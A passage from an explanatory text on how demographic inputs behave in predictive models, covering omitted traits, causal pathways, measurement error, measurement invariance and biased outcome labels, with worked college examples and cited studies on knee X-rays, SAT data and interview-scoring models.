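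Some analysts look instead at feature-importance scores, which divide the credit for a model's predictions among its inputs. This division is partly arbitrary when inputs are correlated. If a dataset contains both age and year of birth, a model can put all the weight on one or half on each and make identical predictions. In the Portuguese data, demographics received 26 percent of the importance in the XGBoost model, yet the typical error was 1.54 with them and 1.49 without them. Correlated inputs can also make it misleading to remove inputs one at a time. The poster survey recorded both gender and sex assigned at birth, so a model that loses one may still have the other. To measure what demographics add, researchers should remove all the related inputs together.

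Even a well-designed test can miss a gain for a small group. If only 5 percent of the college's learners were older, the correction for each of them would still be 0.15, but the average gain over all learners would fall from 0.0054 to about 0.001. The college would then need roughly 4,300 unseen learners, about 215 of them older, for a 50 percent chance of detecting the gain. It should report the gain for older learners separately, with its own interval, because an overall gain near zero could hide a correction that matters for each of them.

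## Does its effect vanish once the missing trait is measured?

People who defend a demographic input often say that it stands in for another trait. If the college's staff believe that age predicts exam marks because older learners plan better, they can give everyone a planning test, add the scores to the model and see how far the weight on age falls. A large fall would support their explanation. Planning scores would then also be a better input than age, because a disorganised 50-year-old would no longer get a higher predicted mark for other older learners' planning.

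The usual summary of the result is

share explained = 1 − (weight on the label with the trait ÷ weight on the label without it).

In the earlier exam example, one standard deviation of planning skill was worth 4 marks, and leaving planning out gave age a weight of 1.6 marks. Adding scores from a perfect planning test would reduce that weight to zero, so planning would explain 100 percent of it. Suppose instead that planning did not vary with age among equally persistent learners, and the 1.6 marks came from lenient marking of older learners' papers. Adding the planning scores would then leave the weight at 1.6, and planning would explain none of it. If older learners planned better, as in the first case, and also got one extra mark from lenient markers, the weight would fall from 2.6 to 1.0, and planning would explain 62 percent of it.

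The college should report both weights as well as the share, because the share is unstable when the original weight is near zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, it should compare differences in predicted probability instead of logistic regression weights, because adding a predictor unrelated to age can change those weights.

Measuring a missing variable can also make an effect grow. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes a hypothetical employer who hires 5.95 percent of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15 percent of those without one. Convictions appear not to matter because nearly all the applicants who have them are men, whom this employer prefers. Among men, the employer hires 6 percent of those with a conviction and 20 percent of those without. Among women, the rates are 1 and 5 percent. If each group had equal numbers of men and women, the overall rates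 would be 3.5 and 12.5 percent. The test is therefore worth running even on an input with a small weight.

### Personality tests in the US Army

Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, ran this kind of test on data from Project A, a large US Army research project on selecting soldiers. They tested whether personality measures predicted outcomes differently by race, using 79 pairings of a measure with an outcome. With the personality measure alone, the standard analysis found different intercepts in 45 pairings and different slopes in 7. Adding a general ability score from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the tests that American recruits take, changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 pairings and about the slope in 3.

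If average ability differs by race, the race coefficient in a model that omits ability will include some of ability's effect, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. Omitting ability can also make the slopes of other traits differ by race. For example, if ability and conscientiousness are more strongly correlated in one group, conscientiousness will seem to matter more in that group.

Of the 45 conclusions about intercept differences, the 32 that changed may include differences that appeared only after ability was added to the model, as well as differences that disappeared. A result can also gain or lose statistical significance when the weight has barely changed. Still, the figures show that a conclusion about bias in a single test depends heavily on what else is in the model. An employer who selects on personality and ability together should check the combination for bias, since a personality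 measure that looks biased by itself may not be biased when used alongside an ability measure.

### Pain that the X-ray grades missed

In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients. Their knees may be more badly damaged, or factors outside the knee, such as stress and isolation, may make the same damage hurt more. This matters for treatment because surgery can help with damage to the knee but not with isolation. Earlier researchers had compared patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-step score that radiologists give to an X-ray. Most of the gap in pain remained, so its cause seemed to lie outside the knee.

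In 2021, a team of computer scientists and economists published a study that used a different measure of damage. They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not in its training data, using a pain scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure of damage in the model | Gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share explained |
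|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The 95 percent intervals were 3 to 16 percent for the grade's share and 33 to 56 percent for the network's. The network also explained more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did (32 percent against 16 for income, and 30 percent against 8 for education).

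The earlier inference was wrong because it treated the grade as a complete record of the damage. The effect of any damage the grade missed stayed in the leftover gap, and researchers attributed it to factors outside the knee. The grade was developed decades earlier in White British populations, so it may well miss kinds of damage that are more common in other patients. When the team cut the network's scores into five bands of the same sizes as the grades, they still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, so the network's advantage did not come only from its finer scale. The network was also doing more than reweighting features that radiologists already record, since adding 19 of them to the regression left the link between its score and pain almost unchanged.

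However, the network learned from reported pain, and Black patients report more of it. If it could recognise Black patients' knees by any sign, it could raise their scores and appear to explain the gap without finding any damage. This is a realistic worry. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such shortcuts, notes that demographic attributes can be recovered from the internal representations of radiology models. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The beer network ranked a random abstainer above a random drinker 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection that the pain team used, according to Dartmouth Health, the hospital system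 whose researchers led the work.

The pain team did check for shortcuts. The network's score still predicted pain after they added race, income and education to the regression, and it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within every group. On patients from clinics not used in training, the score explained 31 percent of the racial gap in pain on average, against 7 percent for the grade. These checks show that the score contains information beyond race, but they don't rule out that it also contains information about race.

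In a more useful experiment, they retrained the network on a set with no Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of it, though even this network could have picked up signs of income or body weight. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team's explanation is that a diverse training set taught the network about damage that is more common in Black patients' knees. That may be right, but a network that had learned to recognise race would show the same improvement. The safer reading is that at least about a fifth of the gap, and perhaps over two fifths, is visible in the knee.

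### Taking the demographics out instead

With language models, researchers sometimes reverse the calculation by removing the effect of demographics from the simulated answers and examining what relationships between traits remain.

In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had five language models fill in a questionnaire on abortion stigma as 627 invented women. Each description gave the woman's age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. The questionnaire has separate scales for how harshly a woman judges herself, how much she worries about other people's judgement and how far she thinks her community condemns abortion. Among the 627 real women in the original research, the correlation between self-judgement and worries about judgement was 0.42. In the answers from GPT-5.4, one of the five models, it was 0.84.

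Such a high correlation could arise if the model moved both scores up or down together according to the woman's demographics. To check, Sharma and colleagues *residualised* the scores. They predicted each score from all the attributes in the description, calculated

residual = score − predicted score,

and correlated the residuals. The figure for GPT-5.4 fell to 0.47. It fell for the other four models too, to between 0.20 and 0.59. The link between self-judgement and community condemnation also fell in four of the five models. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, where it went from 0.84 to 0.86 (real women: 0.30), so the separate effects of the attributes can't be what tied those two scales together.

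The drop in correlation from 0.84 to 0.47 shows how much GPT-5.4 relied on the descriptions. To raise a correlation from 0.47 to 0.84, the attributes would have to account for about 70 percent of the variance in the two scores, on average, even if their effects on both scores were perfectly correlated.

Residualising removes accurate group differences along with stereotyped ones. In the original sample, very religious women scored higher than somewhat religious women on both self-judgement and community condemnation, so real women's scores on the two are correlated partly because of religion. A good simulation should reproduce that part of the correlation, but residualising would remove it. The method can also leave stereotypes in. If a model scores religious teenagers higher than the separate effects of being religious and being a teenager would predict, a regression that only adds up those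 effects will not remove the excess.

It's also hard to know what to compare 0.47 with. The 0.42 for real women still includes the effects of their demographics, and would probably be lower without them. Real women with identical demographics also differ in their experiences and temperament, whereas invented women with identical attributes produce the same prompt. Once the attributes' separate effects are removed, the simulated scores vary only because of combinations of attributes and randomness in the model's answers.

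Residualising can also go wrong with real people because regressing a feature on a proxy does not isolate the proxy's effect, as Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues warn in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). Suppose older learners plan better and are also more likely to use an old email provider. The provider has no effect on planning, but age makes the two correlate. If the college subtracts from each planning score whatever the provider predicts, it will erase part of a real difference in planning skill. To avoid this, the college needs to know what causes what.

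### Which routes lead through the trait?

A causal diagram sets out such assumptions as arrows. The simplest one for the exam example has two routes:

age → planning skill → exam mark

age → exam mark

The lower arrow stands for every route that bypasses planning, including lenient marking. Nabi and Shpitser define the effect along each route by imagining a change in two steps. Suppose younger learners became older but kept their current planning skill. The resulting change in their average result is the *direct effect*. Suppose their planning skill then changed to what it would be at the older age. The further change in their average result is the *indirect effect*. The two add up to the total effect of age.

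To estimate the direct effect, the college compares older and younger learners at each level of planning, then averages those differences using the younger learners' mix of levels:

direct effect = sum over planning levels of (older learners' result − younger learners' result) × share of younger learners at that level.

Suppose the exam is pass or fail and planning is either good or poor.

| | Share who plan well | Pass rate, good planners | Pass rate, poor planners | Overall pass rate |
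|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Older | 60% | 85% | 60% | 75% |

The total difference is 13 points. The direct effect is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 points, which leaves 5 points, or 38 percent of the total, for the effect through planning. If the college weighted the average by the older learners' mix instead, the direct effect would be 7 points and planning would account for 46 percent. The two answers differ because age matters more among poor planners, so cases like this have no single "share explained".

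The arithmetic is easy, but it gives causal effects only under three strong assumptions. First, setting a learner's age group, if that were possible, would have to have the same effect as belonging to it naturally. (Kilbertus and colleagues point out that it is hard even to say what changing someone's race or gender would mean.) Second, nothing unmeasured may influence both who ends up in the older group at this college and how those people plan or perform. Third, nothing unmeasured may influence both planning and exam results.

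The last assumption fails easily. Suppose a quiet home helps people plan and also helps them pass, and is equally common at all ages. Older learners tend to plan better anyway, so a younger learner who plans as well as an older one is more likely to have a quiet home, which raises the younger learner's chance of passing. Comparing equally good planners would then make being older look like a disadvantage, even if age had no direct effect.

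Nabi and Shpitser's formula also requires that the result a person would get as an older learner, at any given level of planning, is unrelated to how well that person would plan as a younger learner. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody can be an older and a younger learner at the same time.

Even a correct diagram does not show which routes are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if people accept the influence of group membership that passes through it. Their example is the University of California at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women's rate was slightly higher. If department choice is resolving, the overall gap is not evidence that admissions staff discriminated. Someone who thinks the university steered women towards those departments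 would not accept department choice as resolving. Nabi and Shpitser also think that whether a route is acceptable depends on the setting, since a fitness test that more men than women pass may be a fair way to choose construction workers but not accountants.

Once someone has decided which routes are acceptable, a designer can try to keep the influence along those and remove the rest. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) calls a decision fair to a person if changing that person's group along only the unfair routes would leave the decision the same. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) examines a university admissions case in which race affects the decision through a test score. If every route from race to the decision counts as unfair, a fair decision must stay the same when a person's race changes, along with everything that race affects.

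The diagram has to come partly from outside the data. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this with two invented worlds, each with a group label, an outcome and two features. In the first, the label affects the first feature, and the best prediction of the outcome uses that feature alone. In the second, the label affects the outcome directly, and the best prediction adds the label to the second feature. They chose the numbers so that this sum always equals the first feature and all the variables have the same joint distribution in both worlds. If the first feature is an acceptable route, the best prediction is fine in the first world and discriminatory in the second, even though every statistic computed from the data is the same in both. The proof depends on effects that cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, although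 analysts often assume they don't happen.

### Why some weight may remain

When the weight on age falls but doesn't reach zero, often the trait explains the whole effect and the college has measured the trait badly. The remaining weight therefore isn't necessarily bias.

Suppose again that planning explains all 1.6 marks, but that the planning test has a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually find acceptable. The weight on age falls only to 0.37 marks, so planning seems to explain 77 percent. With a reliability of 0.5, it would seem to explain 46 percent. Both shares are below the reliability because persistence, which is already in the model, predicts part of planning. The test can add information only about the rest, which varies less than planning as a whole, so the same amount of noise obscures more of it.

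Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which the two correlated 0.49. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the correlation fell to −0.02, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions with the heat ratings, ice cream sales appeared to contribute independently to drowning 92 percent of the time.

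As with the hiring tests described earlier, larger samples make this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would find a separate effect that does not exist, using a test that should be wrong 5 percent of the time. With measures of reliability 0.8, the rate was 9 percent in one case with 300 people and 25 percent in another with 30,000, even though the true correlations in the larger case were only half as strong. Noise in the control variable produces the leftover effect, and more data lets the researcher detect it more reliably. The large datasets that companies use to train predictive models are therefore most likely to yield a statistically significant demographic weight of this kind.

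The remedy is to build the measurement error into the model. If the college has several questions on planning, it can estimate their reliability and correct for it with structural equation modelling, a method that treats the trait as an unobserved cause of the answers. If it has only one score, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and checking whether the conclusion holds across them. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. For the leftover 0.37 marks, it gives

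| Assumed reliability of the planning test | Corrected weight on age |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.37 |
| 0.9 | +0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 |

The college can't tell whether age adds marks, takes them away or does nothing unless it knows whether the reliability is nearer 0.7 or 0.9. In other cases the conclusion depends less on the assumed reliability. Using real survey data, Westfall and Yarkoni found that two similar personality traits, neuroticism and emotionality, each predicted drug use separately at any assumed reliability of at least 0.5.

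A biased measure of the trait causes more trouble than a noisy one, because it can make the weight vanish when it shouldn't. Suppose equally persistent learners of all ages plan equally well, but the tutors who mark the exam also rate planning, and they overrate older learners by 1.6 marks on the exam and by 0.4 standard deviations on planning. With the planning ratings in the model, the weight on age becomes 1.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 0. The test appears to show that age stood for planning, but the weight vanished only because the tutors favoured older learners on both measures. The measure of the trait should therefore come from a different source than the outcome. The knee network did not fully meet this condition, because it learned from the same pain reports it was meant to explain.

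If the test is biased in the opposite direction, the demographic input keeps an effect that comes only from that bias. Suppose older learners do plan better, but a planning test underrates them by 0.2 standard deviations. The model will still assign age an effect of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 marks, even if the test is otherwise precise.

Finally, the remainder may come from another trait that nobody has measured. The college can't rule this out, but it can work out how strong such a trait would have to be. By the omitted-variable formula, the trait's effect multiplied by the gap in it between otherwise matched older and younger learners would have to equal the leftover weight. In the earlier case, one mark remained after a perfect planning test. A trait worth 4 marks per standard deviation would need a gap of 0.25 standard deviations, and a trait worth 2 marks would need a gap of 0.5. The college can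 judge whether this is plausible by comparing it with planning, where the same product was 1.6 marks. A missing trait about 60 percent as important as planning would account for the whole remaining mark, so it would be rash to blame the markers. If the trait had to be three times as important as planning, somebody would probably have noticed it.

The college should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. If the interval for the leftover mark ran from 0.4 to 1.6, a trait only a quarter as important as planning would be enough to make the interval include zero.

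The same calculation works for the 6.1 points of knee pain that the network's score left unexplained. Suppose one standard deviation of some missing cause, such as stress, added 4 points of pain. To explain the whole 6.1 points, Black patients would have to average about 1.5 standard deviations more of it than other patients with the same X-ray score, which is a very large difference for one cause. Three unrelated causes of that strength would each need a gap of only about half a standard deviation, and one of them could be damage inside the knee that X-rays don't show.

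## Do the other features mean the same thing in every group?

A model can give weight to a demographic input because one of the other features is faulty. In world C, older and younger learners are equally persistent, but older learners score 0.21 lower on the questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions, and one of them reads, "When a video game gets hard, I keep playing until I beat it." A persistent 50-year-old who has never played a video game will answer no, and the college will count that answer as a lack of persistence.

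Measurement invariance rules this out. If X is an answer or a score, T is the trait and G is the group, the condition is

P(X | T, G) = P(X | T).

The two sides give the probability of each possible score at trait level T, with and without knowledge of the group. When a single question or feature breaks this condition, psychologists call it *differential item functioning*. A difference in how often two groups say yes is not enough to show this, since the groups may really differ in the trait.

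For scores that rise in a straight line with the trait, the condition has three parts:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error.

*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual grades of invariance. Weak invariance requires only equal loadings across groups, strong invariance also requires equal intercepts, and strict invariance adds an equal amount of random error. World C fails strong invariance because the intercept is 0.21 lower for older learners. The employer's test described earlier, which was noisier for one group, can meet strong invariance and still fail strict invariance.

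### A label that corrects the questionnaire

Kelley's formula shows how much weight age should get when the questionnaire is faulty. Let d be the real gap in persistence between older and younger learners, e the questionnaire's error for older learners, and ρ its reliability. Older learners then average d + e on the questionnaire, while younger learners average 0. For a score of X, the best estimates are

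younger: ρX

older: d + ρ(X − d − e)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

weight on age = (1 − ρ)d − ρe.

In world C there is no real gap, so the weight is −0.7 × (−0.21), or about 0.15. With no error, the formula reduces to the earlier one, which gave the same weight in world A.

In world C, the age term corrects for scores that understate older learners' persistence. An older learner whose true persistence is 1.0 scores 0.79 on average, and the model turns this into 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.15 = 0.70. An equally persistent younger learner also gets 0.70 on average. Without the age term, the older learner would get 0.55. Dropping age to make the model fairer would therefore have the opposite effect. If the college did so and offered an advanced course to everyone scoring more than one standard deviation above the younger average, about 16 percent of younger learners would qualify but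 only 12 percent of older ones.

In world A, by contrast, the age term gives equally persistent learners different predictions, and deleting it makes their predictions equal. Someone who wants equal predictions for equally persistent people should therefore keep the term in world C and drop it in world A, even though its weight is the same in both.

Even in world C, the age term is a crude correction because it adds 0.15 to every older learner's prediction, including that of the 50-year-old who plays video games every night. Replacing the faulty question would be better, but the college has to find it first.

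### Finding the faulty question

The college leaves out the video game question and adds up each learner's other nine answers. It then compares older and younger learners with the same total. This invented example uses three bands in place of the ten possible totals.

| Yes answers to the other nine questions | Younger learners who say yes | Older learners who say yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
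| 4–6 | 60% | 38% | −22 points |
| 7–9 | 80% | 59% | −21 points |

If each band contains the same number of older learners, the average gap is −21 points. If one extra yes raises the questionnaire score by 0.5, this question lowers older learners' average score by 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.1. Two such questions would account for the whole 0.21.

A second faulty question would also distort the matching. Older learners who gave five yes answers would then be more persistent, on average, than younger learners who gave five, and the fair questions would seem to favour older learners. If one standard deviation of persistence raises the chance of a yes by 20 percentage points, this false advantage is about 3 percentage points. The college should therefore *purify* the total by removing the questions it has flagged, matching the learners again on the rest, and repeating this until the list of flagged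 questions stops changing.

Noise causes a similar error even when every question is fair. In world A, older learners are about 0.15 more persistent than younger ones with the same total, because of the effect Kelley's formula describes, so a fair question again shows a gap of about 3 points. A large sample would make that gap statistically significant. *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (Shealy and Stout, 1993) introduced SIBTEST, a procedure that corrects for this error. SIBTEST can also test several questions together, which matters because small biases add up. Five questions that each lowered older learners' results by 8 points would produce nearly the whole shortfall in world C, though perhaps none would stand out alone. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel in the total.

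But if all ten questions understate older learners' persistence by about 4 points each, no question stands out, and older learners just look less persistent. Matching compares each question with the others, so it can find only questions that differ from the rest. Culpepper and colleagues note that studies of invariance assume at least one measure is fair. The college would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to justify that assumption, such as how long learners keep working on a difficult exercise.

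### A second trait in the question

When equally persistent people answer a question differently, it is usually because the question also measures something else. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that bias probably depends on latent variables irrelevant to the test's purpose. In the example, that variable is an interest in video games.

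However, a second trait isn't always irrelevant, and Shealy and Stout proposed distinguishing differential item functioning from bias. Later researchers in the same tradition call the second trait *auxiliary* if the test is meant to cover it, and the resulting difference between groups *benign*. If the test isn't meant to cover it, they call the trait *nuisance* and the difference *adverse*.

Suppose another question reads: "I make a study timetable and stick to it." Older learners say yes 15 percentage points more often than younger learners with the same purified total. The college could establish that the question measures planning as well as persistence by showing that answers to it correlate with answers to other questions about planning, even among equally persistent people. But whether to keep the question depends on what the college ought to mean by persistence, which no analysis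 of the answers can settle. If persistence includes organised follow-through, planning is auxiliary and the question should stay, and if it is only the tendency to stick with a hard problem, planning is a nuisance.

The same problem affects what looks like a real case of world C. Culpepper and colleagues studied Black, Hispanic and White students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. They treated high school grades and three parts of the SAT admissions test as indicators of one common factor. They rejected invariance for the mathematics part in 74.5 percent of the entering classes where they compared Black and White students, and in 29.9 percent of those where they compared Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students with the same standing on the common factor. They found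 no such evidence for the writing part.

This result is strong evidence of a second dimension but weaker evidence of bias. The mathematics part may understate Black students' ability, but an accurate test could produce the same pattern. The common factor is whatever school grades and the SAT parts share. If Black students had less access to good mathematics teaching, they could know less mathematics than White students with the same standing on the common factor. That difference would distort a measure of general academic ability, but a mathematics test should detect it.

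### Features that a machine extracts

The features of a model that scores personality from a video can also mean different things in different groups, although there are no questions to inspect. Tay and colleagues describe how this can arise between a person's trait and the model's score. Groups may present themselves differently on the platform that supplies the data. Younger LinkedIn users, for instance, may not yet have a settled work identity to display. People with the same level of a trait may also behave differently. Women, for example, tend to smile and nod more than men in interviews. The software that converts behaviour into numbers can add errors, since speech recognition makes more mistakes with some dialects and those mistakes carry over into ratings of the transcript's mood. Finally, the model may use or weight features differently for different groups.

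Tay and colleagues suggest checking these stages in order, using groups matched on the outcome label. The check works only if the label itself is sound. If matched men and women smile at different rates, the difference arises in behaviour, and the designer can consider dropping smiles as a feature.

*Machine learning measurement bias* means that a trained model tends to give different scores to people from different groups who have the same outcome label, or to predict one group less accurately. A designer can look for it by comparing scores among people with the same label, scores across whole matched groups, or accuracy across groups, or by fitting a separate line for each group. Whole-group comparisons can miss a bias that favours one group at low outcome levels and the other at high levels, because the groups' average scores may still agree.

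By this definition, the model with the age term is biased in world A, where every feature is sound, and unbiased in world C, where the questionnaire is faulty. The definition applies to the final score, so a finding of bias doesn't show that any feature is defective. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a real difference in the training data can lead a model to use gender as a proxy for the trait, and they suggest training on groups with matching labels. That would remove this reason for using gender, but it would also make the predictions less accurate wherever the real difference exists.

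Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, tried some of these checks on 511 college students, who each recorded answers to six questions in a mock job interview. At least three trained raters scored each student on five personality traits, intelligence and hireability, and the average of their scores was the outcome label. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the labels from about 7,900 features of the students' words, voices and faces. The students' gender was not an input.

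| Trait | Gap in ratings | Gap in predictions | Predicted gap on the ratings' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Hireability | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

(All four gaps favour women. The first two columns are in standard deviations of the ratings and of the predictions respectively.)

Predictions from a weak model cluster around the average. These ran from about 3 to 6, while the ratings ran from 1 to 7. Booth and colleagues point out that dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes a gap look larger, so the uncorrected figures, in which the model exaggerates every gap, are inflated. If the predictions are well calibrated, their standard deviation is that of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two, which was 0.47 for extraversion. The last column uses this relationship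 to make a rough correction. After the correction, the model still more than doubles the extraversion gap, but it gets the openness gap about right and understates the conscientiousness gap.

The extraversion result could come from a feature that needs a different baseline for each gender. Suppose extraverted people raise their pitch when they talk. Women's voices are usually higher than men's, so a model that doesn't know the speaker's gender could mistake an ordinary female voice for an extraverted one. Booth and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they note that pitch and other voice features carry information about gender and probably about the traits.

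They also simulated hiring the top 10 percent. Based on the raters' hireability scores, men and women were selected at equal rates, but the model selected 11 percent of women and 8 percent of men. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's was 0.70, and American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as initial evidence of discrimination. This figure is fragile, though, because the sample included only about 190 men, and replacing four of the selected women with men would have equalised the rates.

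Booth and colleagues hold that any model that uses demographics to measure a construct is inherently biased. World C is a counterexample, because its age term removes a bias that the questionnaire introduced. But according to Booth and colleagues, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores by demographic group, so an American employer couldn't use this correction and would have to repair or drop the faulty feature.

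### Searching for the groups a model gets wrong

Inspecting 7,900 features one by one is impractical. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) works backwards from the prediction errors instead. The method adapts Rasch trees, which psychologists use to split test takers by age, sex or other characteristics when the relative difficulty of the questions differs between the resulting groups.

FairTree takes each person's error, the predicted value minus the recorded one. To check age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total:

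W(k) = sum of (error − average error) over the first k people ÷ (standard deviation of the errors × √n),

where n is the number of people. If errors have nothing to do with age, the total stays near zero. If the model underrates everyone over 40, the total climbs until 40 and then falls. When its largest distance from zero exceeds 1.358, the result is significant at the 5 percent level. FairTree checks every characteristic in this way, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, splits the sample where the evidence is strongest, and starts again within each part. A second running total, of squared errors, picks out groups whose predictions are erratic but not consistently too high or too low.

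In simulations with 500 people, Debelak made the average error differ by 0.2 between two groups of equal size, when individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. FairTree detected the difference in 93.5 percent of runs and falsely reported one in 3.1 percent of runs where the groups did not differ. It detected a difference of 0.25 in 91 percent of runs when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32 percent when it had 50. FairTree could also attribute the error to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, a model marked essays on a certain topic too low, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always found a problem but correctly traced it to the topic in only 66 percent of runs.

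Sorting by exact age means the analyst doesn't have to choose age bands in advance. When Debelak added an error to income predictions for people under 25 and then grouped ages by decade, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25.

For the college, though, FairTree would give the same result in worlds A and C. If the model included age, FairTree would find nothing in either world, even though the questionnaire in world C is faulty. If age were deleted and there were enough learners, it would show that the model underrates older learners in both worlds. FairTree tests whether the predictions are right for each group, and they can be right even when the features measure the groups differently.

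### Equal predictions, unequal measurement

The psychologist Roger Millsap proved that a test that measures two groups in the same way (measurement invariance) generally cannot also predict their outcomes in the same way. Researchers used to assume that it would, as Olivera Aguilar recounts in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (2010). Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts explain the result in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008). If a test measures a single trait with some error, and the groups differ on that trait, then measurement invariance produces different prediction lines for each group. Identical lines therefore mean that measurement invariance has failed, apart from a few unusual cases.

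The formula for the weight on age shows why. Invariant measurement means that e is 0, and identical lines mean that (1 − ρ)d − ρe is 0. Both can hold only if the groups have the same average or the questionnaire is perfectly reliable.

| Real gap (d) | Questionnaire's error for older learners (e) | Invariant measurement? | Weight on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0 | Yes | +0.15 |
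| 0 | −0.21 | No | +0.15 |
| +0.5 | +0.21 | No | 0 |

In the last row, older learners are more persistent, and the questionnaire also overrates them by 0.21. The two effects cancel, so one line fits both groups and age gets no weight. A college that judged its questionnaire by the prediction lines would approve this one and reject the accurate one in the second row. It could even make the accurate questionnaire pass by adding questions biased against younger learners, a consequence that Borsboom and colleagues consider clearly undesirable.

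They also warn that the apparent direction of bias can depend on which measure is used to match people. Suppose the questionnaire in world A is fair, and the tutors' ratings are unbiased but have a reliability of 0.8. Among learners with the same questionnaire score, older ones get ratings 0.15 higher, so the questionnaire wrongly seems to underrate them. Among learners with the same rating, older ones score 0.10 higher on the questionnaire, so it wrongly seems to overrate them.

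Correcting for measurement error in the predictors removes some of these spurious differences. When Culpepper and colleagues did this with the college admissions data, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in intercepts were no longer significant.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that psychologists should define test bias by measurement and not by prediction. That seems right if the question is whether a feature means the same thing in every group. But this definition won't satisfy everyone who wants fair decisions, because an invariant test can still produce different error rates in different groups. Suppose the college in world A accepts everyone who scores above 0 on its fair questionnaire, and the suitable learners are those whose true persistence is above 0. If traits and measurement errors follow bell curves, the college accepts 86 percent of suitable older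 learners and 82 percent of suitable younger ones. It also accepts 22 percent of unsuitable older learners and 18 percent of unsuitable younger ones. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and extended the general results on such differences. To equalise the error rates, the college would generally have to set a different pass mark for each age group.

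## What if the recorded outcome is itself biased?

In world B, the tutors' ratings are 0.15 too high for older learners. The questionnaire is fair, so inspecting its questions will not reveal the bias.

Many models of human behaviour learn from a stand-in like this. Courts use new arrests in place of new offences, and employers use supervisors' ratings in place of performance. Health systems often try to find the patients with the greatest need by predicting who will cost the most. *The Inversion Problem*, an article in a psychology journal, gives the example of a recommender system that is meant to identify preferences but predicts clicks, which are often mindless.

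A recorded outcome does little harm as a stand-in for the true one if its errors are unrelated to the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus independent noise, adding features generally improves predictions of both. But if the error differs between groups, a model given group membership will learn the error too.

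### World B in numbers

Suppose half of the learners are older, and

tutor's rating = persistence + 0.15 × (1 if older, 0 if younger).

The best estimate of persistence is 0.7 × questionnaire score at any age, so the best prediction of the rating adds 0.15 for older learners. If the college removes age and refits the model, the model can't add the 0.15 only for older learners, so it adds the average, 0.075, to everyone's prediction.

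Compared with true persistence, the version with age is right on average for younger learners and 0.15 too high for older ones, so its squared bias averages (0 + 0.15²) ÷ 2 = 0.0113. The version without age is 0.075 too high for everyone, so its squared bias is 0.075² = 0.0056.

| Model | Error against tutors' ratings | Error against true persistence | Average squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| With age | 0.3000 | 0.3113 | 0.0113 |
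| Without age | 0.3056 | 0.3056 | 0.0056 |

The college can calculate only the first column of errors, and those errors are lower when the model keeps age. But removing age halves the squared bias, and the remaining 0.075 doesn't change the model's ranking of the learners.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result in simulated data where group membership affected only the recorded outcome. Leaving the group out could reduce the bias, but most of the usual fairness constraints failed because they relied on the biased record. In the college's case, requiring predictions to match the average rating in each age group would reintroduce the 0.15.

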